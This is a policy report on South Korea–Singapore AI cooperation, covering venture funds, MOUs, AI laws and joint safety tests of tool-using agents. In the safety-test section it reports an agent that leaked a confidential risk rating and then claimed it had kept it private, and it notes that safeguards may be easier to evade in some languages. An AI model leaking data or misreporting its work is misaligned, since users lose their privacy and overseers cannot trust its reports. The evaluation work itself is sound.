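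The study also found that in markets where government-sponsored funds invested more, more companies received venture capital and the average company received more of it. This is evidence that public money mostly adds to private money, but it isn't conclusive, because governments may expand their programmes in places where venture capital is already growing.

The standard warning comes from Canada, where some funds raised money from ordinary savers with the help of generous tax credits. In *Crowding Out Private Equity* (2006), Cumming and MacIntosh concluded that these funds had displaced so much private investment that the total supply of venture capital may have fallen. A subsidised fund can pay more for a stake in a startup. Private funds then face higher prices and lower returns, and their investors leave.

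KVIC's model is closer to the mixed funding that did well in the international study. Private firms choose the startups and must persuade other investors to join before they can use KVIC's money. K-VCC would keep that feature if its sub-funds had to raise substantial outside capital before investing, but it would lose much of it if Korean state institutions supplied most of the money and KVIC Asia picked the companies.

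### Crowding out

About half the money in KVIC's recent funds is public, so it is reasonable to worry that public money is crowding out private investment in South Korea. The ministry replies that private investors avoid some kinds of startup, so public money has little to displace there. Over 20 years, the ministry has helped create early-stage funds worth 6.3 trillion won, and it runs a "Rookie League" for new venture firms.

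Under the December plan, according to 김, the ministry will raise the public share by 5 to 10 percentage points in fields where private money is hard to find and lower it where private money is easy to find. This is a sensible response to crowding out, provided officials can tell the two kinds of field apart.

Other parts of the plan make it harder to tell what counts as private money. Pension funds supplied only 3% of the money going into venture funds in the first three quarters of 2026. When they invest alongside the fund of funds, the ministry wants public money to take the first losses and pension funds to get a larger share of high profits. Since July, the minister has also been able to ask public pension and other statutory funds to invest, and their managers must cooperate unless they have a special reason to refuse.

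The ministry's August fund for pension funds, banks and industry already offers first-loss cover and put options in return for a smaller public stake (성, 2026, *연기금·금융권 벤처투자 끌어낸다…1조원 'LP성장펀드' 출범*). The ratio of private to public money, which the ministry often cites, doesn't measure the risk the state takes on.

In Singapore, K-VCC is unlikely to crowd out much foreign capital, because so little of it reaches Korean startups. The fund is more likely to waste money by giving good terms to foreign investors who would have invested in Korean startups anyway.

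### Pressure to invest at home

Public venture funds have political owners, who usually want the money spent on their own voters. The ministry now requires funds in its general domestic programmes to invest at least 20% in companies outside the Seoul area. It also plans special funds of 2 trillion won for regional companies and 3 trillion won for very young ones by 2030. These restrictions give managers fewer companies to choose from and could push them into weak investments near a deadline.

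There is little evidence that this has hurt returns. Regional funds returned 9.7% a year, according to KoreaTechDesk, above the fund of funds' overall average. Managers in the foreign programme also invested more than twice the required amount in Korean companies, so the rule can't have been much of a burden for most of them.

That evidence comes from funds with modest quotas, though, and K-VCC's quota could be larger. The August description of K-VCC was mainly about Korean startups. A foreign investor who wants exposure to South Korea might welcome that focus, but one who wants the best AI companies in Asia would probably choose another fund.

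### Returns

The 368 KVIC-backed funds that had sold all their investments and closed by August 2026 had an average internal rate of return of 8.6%, an annual return that accounts for when investors paid money in and got it back. At that rate, 100 won grows to about 228 won in ten years.

The ministry doesn't compare that average return with any alternative. If an ordinary stock index did as well over the same years, the return was poor, since venture investors bear more risk and can't easily sell. It was still good for a policy that would have been worth running at some cost to taxpayers. The average also covers only closed funds, and a fund tends to stay open when it holds companies it can't sell.

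KVIC's defenders can point out that its fund of funds makes investments that private investors avoid. Funds that closed in 2025 returned 7.5%, according to KoreaTechDesk, and the 20-year average was then about 8%. Without film, culture and angel investment (very early investment, typically by individuals), the return rises to 9.3%. This figure is more relevant to an AI fund, although it still covers many industries and comes from years before the current AI boom.

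The funds' time limit may reduce returns. They can run for up to 10 years, and speakers at a forum in June 2026 argued that AI and deep-tech companies need longer, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Korea Fund of Funds Must Play a Role in Long-Term Investment*. A chip startup can spend several years on its first product, so a fund that invests halfway through its term may have to sell its stake before the startup has many customers.

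To make selling easier, the ministry plans funds worth 2 trillion won by 2030 to buy out earlier investors. These would help managers wind up their funds on time, but if public money is the main buyer, the sale price is weak evidence of what a company is worth to anyone else.

Foreign investors in K-VCC would also be concerned about currency. The 8.6% appears to be a return in won, while K-VCC has a dollar target and will probably report in dollars. If the won lost 3% a year against the dollar, an 8.6% return would shrink to about 5.4% in dollars. For its record to attract much foreign money, KVIC Asia will need to show dollar returns after fees, preferably for the AI and deep-tech funds alone.

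## The alliance, the joint research programme and the signed agreements

The March announcement included the SME ministry's venture fund and three initiatives from the science ministry: the AI Alliance, a 50 billion won research programme, and a group of MOUs between universities, companies and public agencies. The alliance has the most ambitious plans of the three, but by early December 2026 there was no public sign that it had started work. Most of the visible activity came from two much smaller agreements, on self-driving shuttles and public safety technology.

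### What the alliance is for

The ministries tasked the alliance with jointly fostering AI startups, researching next-generation AI, and exchanging people and companies, according to The Asia Business Daily. Its first members are to come from the organisations at the summit.

That leaves open who the members are, because not everyone who attended develops AI. Gun Kim, an academic at NTU, spoke to President Lee there about how civil engineering could help Singapore become an AI hub. NTU would presumably qualify as a member because Kim attended, but neither ministry has named NTU or anyone else as a member.

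The alliance still has no published charter or budget. It also has no secretariat, which is probably its biggest problem for now, because nobody is responsible for calling the first meeting. Neither government appears to have announced a meeting or a launch since March, but they never set a deadline, so the alliance isn't formally late.

Officials from the two countries kept meeting about technology, but under other agreements. In May 2026 Ku Hyuk-chae, South Korea's first vice minister of science, met Singapore's ambassador, Wong Kai Jiun, in Seoul. They agreed to look for a practical way for the two governments to work together and to expand joint research, Digital Today reports. The aim was to carry out the November 2025 MOU on digital cooperation and the March MOU on science and technology.

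On 7 July the governments agreed to set up a joint consultative body on digital cooperation, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation. The body will help carry out the November 2025 MOU, and it could do some of the work the ministries planned for the alliance. It is also much easier to organise than a network of companies and universities, which has to persuade its members to take part, because the governments can send officials who already do this work.

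In December 2022, South Korea's science ministry and Singapore's communications ministry signed an MOU to prepare for joint research and exchanges of information on AI. The MOU would also help businesses adopt the technology, according to *Securing AI Collaborations between Singapore and Republic of Korea* (2022), a notice from what is now Singapore's digital ministry (MDDI). The alliance's research aim therefore repeats a promise made more than three years before the summit.

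In *Singapore envoy sees new opportunities in strategic ties with South Korea* (Choi, 2026), Ambassador Wong lists advanced technology and research as one of five areas of the Strategic Partnership. He also cites the Digital Partnership Agreement and a wider digital trade pact, which South Korea joined in 2024, the first country to do so after the founders, Singapore, New Zealand and Chile.

An active alliance could still be useful, because MOUs mostly connect organisations in pairs, while a startup entering a foreign market needs several partners at once. For example, a Korean company with software for spotting faults on a production line might need a Singaporean factory to test it, a local IT firm to install it and a university team to improve it. A good network could introduce the company to all three.

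But other organisations already do much of this. NIPA, the Korean IT promotion agency, has a support centre in Singapore that helps companies find local partners, take part in trade shows and get office space. KOSA, South Korea's AI and software industry association, promised to bring ten AI companies to a Singapore technology show in September 2026. Its Singapore Technology Week exhibitor page, *KOREA AI·SOFTWARE INDUSTRY ASSOCIATION*, describes it as the only such body the Korean government officially recognises. That makes KOSA an obvious candidate for the alliance, though it didn't need the alliance to organise the trip.

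Korean companies have also been setting up in Singapore on their own. By November 2026 the AI chip designers FuriosaAI and Rebellions both had bases there for their Southeast Asian business, according to *싱가포르가 택한 AI 전략은 '활용'…한국 기업에 러브콜* (김, 2026), an article in ZDNet Korea. If the alliance starts work, counting the Korean companies in Singapore will be a poor way to judge it, because the number was already growing.

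### The 50-billion-won research programme

The research programme is a firmer commitment than the alliance because it has a budget, a start date and two agencies to plan it. Its budget, unlike the venture fund's, is set in won, so its dollar value changes with the exchange rate. The 50 billion won was worth about $34 million in March and about $36 million in August, after the won strengthened.

Digital Today reports that the planning agencies are South Korea's Institute for Information & Communications Technology Planning & Evaluation (IITP) and AI Singapore, a national research programme. They were to start planning projects together in 2026. They do not appear to have published any topics or invited researchers to apply.

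The science ministry could give projects with Singapore their promised priority by, for example, having reviewers award extra points to teams with a Singaporean partner or holding a separate competition for them. If projects with Singapore got 60% of the money, they would receive 6 billion won a year, or about $4 million, and the rest could go to work with other countries. Ku and Wong also discussed research among several Asia-Pacific countries when they met in May, so the ministry may well be considering a wider group.

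Singapore hasn't announced any money for the programme. AI Singapore's part in the planning doesn't commit it to pay for the projects, although it would be odd for the agency to help design research that its own scientists couldn't afford to join. In many international programmes, each government pays its own researchers. Under that arrangement, the Singaporean half of a joint project would need a Singaporean grant, possibly from the country's S$1 billion plan for public AI research.

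If Singapore doesn't contribute, South Korea will have to choose between paying researchers abroad and funding projects in which Singaporean researchers do little. The first option spreads the money thinner, and the second makes the research less collaborative.

It is also unclear whether the programme has its first year's funding. The National Assembly passed South Korea's 2027 budget on 2 December 2026. The science ministry will get 29.7 trillion won, including about 9.4 trillion for AI, as 김 (2026) reports in *[AI는 지금] AI 3강에 9.4조 쏟는 한국…경쟁국 전략은*. The article describes plans for Korean AI models, computing infrastructure and the use of AI in industry. If the programme's 50 billion won were split evenly over five years, each year's share would be about 0.1% of that AI money, too little to expect in a news summary of the budget. The ministry's detailed spending plans, or an invitation to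 apply for grants, would show whether the programme is funded.

Ten billion won a year is enough for a modest university programme of, say, ten concurrent projects at 1 billion won (about $685,000) a year each. It is far too little to train a leading AI model, but neither side seems to want that from this partnership. The head of the Korea office of Singapore's Economic Development Board told Korean companies in November that Singapore wasn't suitable for developing frontier models because it has little land and imports its energy. Singapore's government concentrates on applying AI that others have developed.

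Applied research would suit both countries better. President Lee had suggested AI for manufacturing as an area where they could lead, and Singapore's government is working with about 30 local manufacturers on efficiency and on AI that inspects products from images, according to 김. A Korean team could, for example, develop an inspection model at home and test it at one of those manufacturers. That would give the researchers data from a second country and show whether the model still worked on unfamiliar products.

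The Graduate School of AI at KAIST, one of South Korea's leading science universities, signed an MOU with the National University of Singapore's School of Computing. The ministries described its subject only as AI research, and neither university appears to have announced a joint project or student exchange since. Academics often write papers with foreign colleagues without an MOU, so the agreement would be more useful if it helped the two schools exchange students, share equipment or settle who owns a joint invention. It may also give them a head start when the joint research programme opens for applications.

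### The science and technology MOU

The science ministry also signed an MOU with Singapore's Ministry of Trade and Industry on 2 March. This agreement is separate from the research programme and covers much more than AI. Bae Kyung-hoon, South Korea's deputy prime minister and science minister, signed it with Tan See Leng, who is in charge of energy and of science and technology at the trade ministry. The trade ministry's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2026) gives the agreement's aim as developing and strengthening cooperation in science and technology, and links to the full text.

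Under the MOU, the two countries will share policies and exchange staff in fields such as quantum technology, small modular reactors (nuclear reactors that can be built largely in factories), and space and satellites, according to The Asia Business Daily. The science ministry announced the research programme's budget separately at the AI Connect Summit, so that money isn't part of the MOU.

Even so, the MOU may do more for joint AI research than the alliance does. Two ministries back it, and by May officials were already discussing how to carry it out. But they were still talking about looking for a system of cooperation, which suggests the MOU hadn't created one.

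### How seven MOUs and five MOUs make eleven

The ministries' count of seven MOUs at the summit is probably right. NCS (2026), a Singaporean technology services company, announced its MOU with the self-driving vehicle company Autonomous A2Z as a two-party agreement. A2Z's other partners, SMRT and Tong Tar, therefore probably have separate MOUs.

*Visit by President of the Republic of Korea Lee Jae Myung* (Prime Minister's Office, Singapore, 2026) lists the subjects of the five MOUs from the leaders' meeting as civil nuclear energy, science and technology, intellectual property, digital technology for public safety, and the environment. The public safety MOU is also one of the seven, so there are 11 different MOUs in all.

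| MOU | Among the summit's seven | Among the governments' five | Reported activity by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| KAIST Graduate School of AI and National University of Singapore School of Computing | Yes | No | None |
| Autonomous A2Z and NCS | Yes | No | Shuttle shown in Singapore; service for NCS staff planned |
| Autonomous A2Z and SMRT | Yes | No | None |
| Autonomous A2Z and Tong Tar | Yes | No | None |
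| Lablup and PTCsys | Yes | No | None specific to the MOU |
| Lablup and Knovel | Yes | No | None specific to the MOU |
| NIPA and HTX | Yes | Yes | Korean funding for trials in Singapore planned for 2027 |
| Science and technology | No | Yes | Officials discussed it in May |
| Intellectual property | No | Yes | None |
| Civil nuclear energy | No | Yes | Outside AI |
| Environment | No | Yes | Outside AI |

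Chew gives another total, writing for HTX that Singaporean and Korean organisations signed five other MOUs the same day. The official list has only four others. Chew probably also counted the joint statement on upgrading the free trade agreement, which the leaders announced with the five MOUs.

English reports also misspell some of the names. Lablup appears as "Rablup" and "Rableup", since L and R are easily confused when Korean uses the same letter for both. Knovel became "Gnoble" in one translation, and HTX's chief executive, Chan Tsan, became "Chan Chan". Readers searching for news of these agreements need the correct spellings to find the companies' own announcements.

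The intellectual property MOU has some connection with AI but isn't on the summit's list. It is between South Korea's Ministry of Intellectual Property (MOIP) and the Intellectual Property Office of Singapore, according to MOIP's *Korea and Singapore Open a New Chapter in Intellectual Property Cooperation* (2026). The ministry called it the first concrete result in intellectual property since the Strategic Partnership began. It covers cooperation between the two offices and doesn't fund AI companies.

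President Lee said at the press conference that Temasek would join its subsidiary Seviora in the investment partnership with Korea Development Bank, according to Reuters' *South Korea's Lee holds summit with Singapore's Wong on AI, tech cooperation* (2026). Temasek's involvement could make this agreement much more important than most of the others. But Lee described it as general investment cooperation, and the partners haven't announced an amount or a list of AI companies to invest in.

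### Self-driving shuttles

Among the company agreements, the one between Autonomous A2Z and NCS has the most detailed plan. A2Z supplies the vehicles and their self-driving technology. NCS, owned by the Singaporean telecoms company Singtel, connects them to its customers' other systems and protects them against cyberattacks. The companies plan demonstrations, pilot services and training for each other's staff. They also want to add self-driving features to some vehicles already in use and collect better data from them.

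Before the state visit, A2Z already had a joint venture in Singapore, A2G, with a company called KILSA Global, and a place in a smart city project. It was also the first Korean company to get a Singapore licence for self-driving vehicles. In the United Arab Emirates it had a joint venture with the AI company Space42, and in Japan it had signed an MOU with the trading company Kanematsu. A2Z was already pursuing foreign markets, so it would probably have looked for a partner like NCS even without a presidential summit.

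NCS brings experience with large public customers. A2Z has worked mostly in Korea, where as of March it had run 82 self-driving vehicles and covered about 940,000 kilometres. In Singapore, it has to learn new roads and rules and persuade agencies that have never worked with it. NCS is a local firm that already builds systems for the government, so it could make persuading those agencies much easier.

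In July 2026, A2Z showed its ROii shuttle at an NCS event in Singapore. ROii is a Level 4 vehicle, which means it can drive without a human ready to take over, but only in the places and conditions its makers designed it for. The two companies plan to start with a service for NCS employees, according to Internet Info Agency (2026). The article calls A2Z "AutonomousA2G", confusing it with the joint venture, and dates the MOU to March 2024, two years too early.

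At the same event, an operator in Singapore remotely drove a Hyundai car on a test site in Hwaseong, South Korea. A safety driver sat in the car but did not have to step in. The demonstration tested the connection between the two countries well, but it was much weaker evidence about the self-driving software because a human was driving. Remote control is still useful in such a service, since an operator can help a shuttle that meets something it can't handle.

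The staff shuttle is a sensible first step, but A2Z's first customer, NCS, is also its partner. A paid contract with a transport operator or public agency would be better evidence of demand. SMRT, which runs trains and buses in Singapore, would be an especially useful customer, but neither it nor the transport company Tong Tar appears to have announced a trial with A2Z since March.

### Sharing AI chips

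Lablup's two MOUs are about computing. The company makes Backend.AI, a platform for analysing data, training AI models and running the finished applications. The platform can also divide a GPU, the costly type of chip that does most AI computing, among several users. Ten GPUs would be enough for 40 students who each needed a quarter of one.

Lablup's agreement with PTCsys covers high-performance computing for AI, and its agreement with Knovel covers AI research and education. PTCsys might supply computers with Backend.AI installed, and Knovel might use the platform in courses for companies, but the ministries didn't give that much detail. If so, the two agreements would complement each other well, because companies that learn the platform in a course are more likely to buy it, and PTCsys could then sell them the machines.

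Lablup presented Backend.AI at a Singapore trade show on 29 September 2026, as Singapore Technology Week's *Backend.AI* (2026) records. It shared a stand with KOSA, so it probably came as one of the association's ten companies. Lablup was therefore still pursuing the Singaporean market six months after the summit, but the visit doesn't show that either MOU had brought in a customer, since any Korean software company could have gone to the show without an MOU.

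### Public safety technology

HTX develops and supplies technology for Singapore's police, fire service and other public safety agencies. President Lee and Prime Minister Wong watched HTX sign its MOU with NIPA. The two agencies agreed to explore shared interests, use their existing programmes for joint work, support promising companies and exchange expertise through workshops and conferences. They are particularly interested in dual-use technology, which has both civilian and security uses.

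Most of the practical work would go through Hatch, HTX's innovation centre. Hatch runs DimensionX, an international competition in which companies propose technology for public safety problems. NIPA would encourage Korean startups to enter, and the agencies will look at whether its grants could help them take part. This division of labour makes sense because HTX knows what the police and fire service need, and NIPA can identify Korean companies that might supply it.

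Deeply, a Korean startup whose AI analyses sound, has already won a place in an HTX trial worth about $100,000. The trial is a proof of concept, a small test of whether a technology works for a particular customer. 김 does not link it to the MOU, so it should not be counted as a result of the summit. But it does show that a small Korean company can use the route the two agencies want to promote.

Being able to name a government agency as a customer may be worth more to a startup than the $100,000, because buyers are wary of products that nobody else has used and the agency's approval makes the next sale easier. Ko Byoung-chul, a computer scientist at Keimyung University, makes the same argument about South Korea in 김's December article. Ko wants the government to buy commercial AI services from Korean companies instead of developing its own, so that startups can build the record they need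 to win other customers.

Some Singaporean defence and public safety projects are open to foreign companies without a local subsidiary. Yeom Chang-yeol, who runs NIPA's centre in Singapore, advises Korean companies to start with such projects or with a local sales agent. Opening an office and hiring staff before earning any revenue makes the first attempt expensive. This advice is more useful to a small startup than an invitation to join an alliance. It also means that the number of new Korean offices in Singapore will understate how much business Korean companies do there.

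In 2027 NIPA plans to start helping to cover the cost when a Singaporean agency or a large IT services company wants to test a Korean product. It plans to invite applications in March and begin the trials in April. NIPA is also considering short-term office space for companies that have won a contract and need to work in Singapore while they carry it out.

The new scheme should produce more trials, because the Singaporean side will risk less money on an unfamiliar product. But a trial under the scheme will be weaker evidence of demand than Deeply's place in HTX's own project, because an agency may be willing to test a product at South Korea's expense and then decline to buy it.

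## AI rules, standards and safety between the two countries

At the AI Connect Summit, Balakrishnan suggested that the two countries work together on trusted AI supply chains and interoperable standards and systems. South Korea doesn't appear to have taken up any of these as a project. The March 2026 commitments contain no binding AI safety duty for either government or any company. The most useful joint work on safety has come from the two countries' AI safety institutes, which ran the same tests on the same AI agents and compared results.

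### Balakrishnan's three proposals

Balakrishnan described a trusted supply chain as running "from data, to code, to deployment, to monitoring". Suppose a Singaporean hospital buys a Korean program that reads chest scans. The Korean company may have built it on another firm's model and trained it on images from several hospitals. If one of those hospitals turns out to have mislabelled its images, the buyer needs to know whether they were used to train its version of the program. In a trusted supply chain, the buyer could find this out from records and would know who has to fix the fault.

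Interoperable standards would let a company test an AI product once and have the result accepted in both countries. If both used the same test of whether an AI customer service agent leaks personal data, a Korean developer could show a Singaporean buyer the report from its test in Korea.

Interoperable systems work together technically. For example, a Korean shopping agent can order from a Singaporean retailer only if the retailer's software can process the agent's requests. The two countries already have compatibility rules for simpler technology. Under their Digital Partnership Agreement, each government is to base its electronic invoicing rules on international frameworks, so that accounting software in one country can read an invoice from the other. Compatibility doesn't make AI safe, because an agent that can read a foreign company's database can also leak it.

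South Korea's plans for the alliance left out all three proposals. The nearest thing to a response came on 7 July, when Ryu Je-myung, the second vice minister of science, met Foo Chi Hsia of Singapore's digital ministry in Seoul. 김 reports that they discussed their countries' main AI policies and the planned consultative body on digital cooperation, which is meant to follow up on the leaders' summit. The body would be a natural place to work on standards, but neither government has published an agenda for it.

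### What the agreements require

The 2022 MOU on AI was already similar to Balakrishnan's proposal on standards. K-ERC's *MSIT to sign AI MoU with MCI of Singapore*, which carries the Korean science ministry's announcement, describes a plan for checking whether AI products are reliable. Singapore's digital regulator, the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), and its privacy regulator would exchange information with the Korean ministry and TTA, a Korean standards body. They would also work towards using each other's checks and discuss compatibility and pilot projects.

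The announcement labelled this plan a draft, and the two countries don't appear to have since set up a scheme for recognising each other's checks. Other parts were more concrete, such as joint research on energy-efficient buildings, which had a planned budget of 1.6 billion won over two years, half of it from Singapore. That is an encouraging precedent for the research programme due to start in 2027.

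The November 2025 MOU on digital cooperation commits the two countries to work more closely and explore a joint committee, according to Digital Policy Alert's *South Korea and Singapore adopted Memorandum of Understanding on digital cooperation*. The governments signed a separate AI safety agreement the same day. Wong said then that they would collaborate on AI safety and governance to build trust in the technology. Public summaries of the two agreements include no duty to test AI systems before release or report accidents.

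The Digital Partnership Agreement has more legal weight because it is a treaty. Its text, which Singapore's Ministry of Trade and Industry provides in *Digital Partnership Agreement*, replaced the free trade agreement's chapter on electronic commerce with one on the digital economy. The free trade agreement therefore already covers AI, but only lightly. The ministry's official summary gives only a promise to encourage good practice in AI governance, which doesn't require companies to do anything.

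Other parts of the chapter are firmer and could help companies that sell AI. Neither country may charge customs duties on electronic transmissions or treat a digital product from the other, such as a computer program, less favourably than similar products. But the chapter doesn't apply to government procurement, so a Korean startup couldn't rely on it when selling to Singapore's police.

President Lee said in March that the planned upgrade of the free trade agreement would cover digital trade, supply chains and the green economy, according to South Korea's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. His list didn't include AI. Talks on digital trade could well produce a stronger article on AI, but neither government has promised one.

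The MOU on AI for public safety, also from March, covers the use of AI by public safety services. It doesn't set safety rules for AI itself, so any binding duties still come from each country's own laws.

Progress on common rules may come through ASEAN instead. Singapore plans to seek closer alignment between ASEAN members' approaches to AI governance when it chairs the group in 2027, as Goh (2026) reports in *Singapore to advance AI agenda as Asean chair*. South Korea isn't a member, but Lee proposed closer cooperation on AI at the Korea-ASEAN summit in Manila in November, according to *President proposes AI partnership, content initiatives to ASEAN* (2026). A regional standard would be more useful to a Korean exporter than one shared only with Singapore, but much harder to agree on.

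### A binding law and a set of voluntary frameworks

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Some reports call it the world's first comprehensive AI law, and others call it the second, after the European Union's. Ynetnews' *South Korea launches landmark laws to regulate AI* (2026) explains that the EU adopted its law earlier but is applying it in phases through 2027, so South Korea's was the first to take full effect.

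South Korea's AI law regulates only high-impact AI, generative AI and the most powerful models, according to *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* (Jie, 2026). High-impact AI means systems that could seriously affect people in fields listed in the law, such as healthcare. Singapore has no comparable law. It publishes voluntary frameworks for companies, and its ordinary laws on matters such as personal data and medical devices also apply to AI.

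| | South Korea | Singapore |
|---|---|---|
| Main instrument | AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026 | Model AI Governance Frameworks, the first from 2019 |
| Legal force | Binding | Voluntary |
| Who it covers | Companies that offer AI in South Korea, including foreign ones | Any organisation that chooses to use them |
| Transparency | Companies must tell users in advance about high-impact or generative AI, and label some generated content | Companies should tell people when they are dealing with AI |
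| Risk management | Required for high-impact AI and the most powerful models | Recommended in proportion to risk |
| Penalties | Fines of up to 30 million won (about $20,000), mostly deferred for at least a year | None under the frameworks |

According to *South Korea AI Basic Act*, a guide for exporters from the US International Trade Administration, companies need a risk management plan, user safeguards, human oversight and records for high-impact AI, and they must be able to explain how the system reaches its results. The rules for the most powerful models apply only to those trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations that also meet other criteria. A startup that adapts an existing model for one industry is very unlikely to reach that level.

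Foreign companies without a Korean office must appoint a local representative if they have at least 1 trillion won in annual revenue, 10 billion won in revenue from AI services, or a million daily users in South Korea. Most young Singaporean startups would fall below all three thresholds, but they would still have to meet the law's other requirements.

South Korea can fine companies for failing to appoint a representative, disobeying a corrective order or refusing an inspection, according to Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026). The maximum fine of 30 million won is trivial for a large company, but an order to suspend a product could cost far more. The duties already apply, but the science ministry is holding back most investigations and fines during the grace period, except in cases of serious harm, such as deaths or human rights violations.

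More immediately, companies can't always tell whether the law covers them. In *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선*, 김 (2026) reports a warning from Kang Ji-won, a lawyer at Bae, Kim & Lee, that a bank that builds its own AI to judge loan applications could argue that it provides customers with loans, not AI, and so has no duties under the law. Applicants might then never learn that AI had assessed them. Kang didn't claim this reading was correct, and wants the government to rule it out.

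On 6 November, South Korea's National AI Strategy Committee decided to amend existing laws where possible and to clarify companies' duties before adding new ones, according to *AI 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선…국가AI전략위 3차 전체회의서 확정* (김, 2026). Members of the National Assembly had proposed 477 bills mentioning AI in about 29 months. The committee also wants a separate law for defence and national security, which the AI Basic Act leaves out. This matters for the cooperation between NIPA and HTX because some of the dual-use products they want to promote could fall under either law.

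Singapore supports its frameworks with testing tools. AI Verify, released in 2022, lets a company check its own system against principles such as fairness and transparency. The tool produces a report but sets no pass mark. A second tool, Project Moonshot, tests large language models and applications built on them.

In January 2026 IMDA added a framework for AI agents, which carry out tasks in several steps using tools such as email and databases. It advises companies to limit the data and tools an agent can access, keep people accountable for its actions, test it before use and monitor it afterwards. It also recommends that people be able to approve the agent's most important actions.

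South Korea is still debating how to handle AI agents. Jeong Jun-hwa, a researcher at the National Assembly Research Service, argues that the AI Basic Act doesn't adequately divide responsibility between an agent's developer and the company that runs it. Jeong also notes that checking an agent's work at the end may be too late, while approving every step removes much of the benefit of using one. Both countries need to decide which actions should require approval, so this would be a good subject for a first joint standard.

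### What the joint safety tests found

The Korean and Singaporean AI safety institutes had already tested agents together in a wider exercise with other countries, described in the UK AI Security Institute's *International joint testing exercise*. During that exercise, they noticed that agents could mishandle sensitive data even when nobody was trying to trick them, so they designed their own test to study the problem.

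*An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh et al., 2026) gives the full results. Each institute designed six everyday office or personal tasks, such as welcoming new employees, handling refunds and booking flights. The files contained information that the agent shouldn't pass on, such as passwords or health details. At each institute, three AI models, known only as A, B and C, attempted all twelve tasks ten times, for a total of 720 runs.

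Another AI model played the user and graded the results by answering 5 to 15 yes-or-no questions per task about whether the agent had done the task correctly and whether it had handled the data safely. The institutes agreed on the tasks and questions but built their testing software separately, to see whether using different software affected the findings.

| Tasks designed by | Model | Fully safe runs in Singapore | Fully safe runs in South Korea | Fully safe and correct runs in Singapore | Fully safe and correct runs in South Korea |
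|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | A | 52% | 57% | 17% | 15% |
| Singapore | B | 100% | 98% | 58% | 35% |
| Singapore | C | 55% | 47% | 23% | 27% |
| South Korea | A | 46% | 40% | 21% | 20% |
| South Korea | B | 60% | 53% | 36% | 32% |
| South Korea | C | 37% | 38% | 19% | 18% |

No model was reliable across all the tasks, and doing a task correctly didn't guarantee safety. In one task, a pushy customer asked about a late delivery and demanded the supplier's name and prices, which were confidential. In Singapore's runs, models A and C met every correctness requirement but broke at least one safety rule every time.

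In a refund task, one agent correctly noted that it mustn't reveal the customer's internal risk rating. It then included the rating in a message to the customer and reported that it had kept the rating private. A tester who read only the agent's report would have marked that run as safe.

Baek and colleagues conclude that results are hard to reproduce with separately built software, but the two institutes' averages are closer than that suggests. Their shares of fully safe runs never differ by more than about eight percentage points. The largest gap is in how often model B completed Singapore's tasks both safely and correctly (58% against 35%), and it comes almost entirely from differences in correctness.

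But averages can hide differences on single tasks. On the late delivery task, model A met 43% of the safety requirements in Singapore's runs and 58% in South Korea's. Agents in South Korea's runs also failed more often to reach the step where a leak could happen, and the institutes left those safety questions out of the scores. For model A on Singapore's tasks, this removed 13% of the safety questions in South Korea's runs and 2% in Singapore's.

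The two countries' results differed much more in an earlier round of testing. Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Testing AI Agents for Data Leakage Risks in Realistic Tasks* (2026) reports that the best model was fully safe and correct in 39% of Singapore's runs and 8% of South Korea's. The institutes attributed this gap to differences in their software and test set-up. They then refined the tests, which may have brought the later results closer, but they also changed the models, so the two rounds aren't directly comparable.

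In the earlier round, human reviewers checked a tenth of the runs and disagreed with the AI grader on 18% of the safety scores at both institutes. That is too much disagreement for a certificate that decides whether a product can go on sale. The tests are already good enough to help developers find faults.

### A Korean hiring tool in Singapore

Suppose a startup in Seoul sells software that ranks job applicants and sends a welcome email to whoever gets the job. The startup has customers in Korea and now wants one in Singapore.

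In South Korea, a startup selling hiring software first has to decide whether its product is high-impact AI. Hiring is probably covered, although Kang says it is unclear whether other personnel work is. Even if a manager makes the final choice, the startup must consider how much the software influenced the result. For example, if the software cuts 500 applicants to a shortlist of 20 and the manager interviews only those, it has in effect rejected 480 people.

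The startup can ask the law's help desk, which KOSA runs. KOSA has contacts in Singapore, so it would be well placed to explain each country's rules to companies from the other.

If the product is high-impact, the startup needs a risk management plan, human oversight, records and a way to explain the rankings. Applicants need to know that AI is assessing them, and the startup's contract with the employer should specify who tells them. Littler's *Understanding South Korea's New AI Law* advises multinational employers to review their arrangements with suppliers and what they disclose in the workplace.

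In Singapore, the startup does not need a general AI licence. It could follow the voluntary frameworks and test its system with AI Verify, and a cautious customer might require both. The employer must comply with Singapore's data protection law when it handles job applications. A workplace fairness law, due to take effect in 2027, will ban discrimination in hiring on grounds such as age, sex and race.

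The startup could reuse much of its Korean work. Its records, risk plan and tests for data leaks would all be relevant to a Singaporean buyer. If it had spent ten weeks on testing in Korea and the buyer accepted the results from eight of them, it would need to repeat only two weeks of tests and run any new local ones.

Since Singapore doesn't require an AI certificate for this product, the saving would depend mainly on what buyers accept. The two governments could help by publishing a table that matches each Korean requirement with the closest part of AI Verify. In 2023, Singapore and the United States similarly matched AI Verify with an American risk framework.

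A Singaporean startup entering South Korea would gain less from shared tests than a Korean startup entering Singapore. A good AI Verify report could support its risk assessment, but the startup would still have to meet the Korean law's requirements for notices, oversight and records.

Some tests would have to be local. A Korean company's past applicants are mostly Korean, so their data can't show whether the software treats Singapore's Chinese, Malay and Indian applicants fairly. The startup could measure bias with the same method but would need new data. Early observations from a testing exercise with several Asian countries, reported in IMDA's *SG AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge 2026* (2026), also suggest that safeguards may be easier to get around in some languages than in others.

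The joint tests included two tasks similar to sending the startup's welcome email. In one, the agent had to follow a company's data policy without revealing details such as salaries, and model B completed the task correctly and safely in all ten runs at both institutes. In the other, some agents guessed new employees' email addresses instead of looking them up, which could send private information to a stranger. But the institutes didn't test whether AI ranks applicants fairly, which matters most for this product. They also kept the models' names secret, so the startup can't use the results to choose one.

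Medical AI would face stricter requirements. A Korean program that diagnoses patients would have to satisfy both the hospital buying it and Singapore's Health Sciences Authority, which regulates medical devices. The authority met its Korean counterpart in December 2022 to discuss AI medical devices, and the two agreed to work more closely. A shared test could give both regulators the same evidence about the software's accuracy, but each would still have to decide whether the software was safe enough for patients in its own country.

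## How much the alliance matters beside larger AI investments

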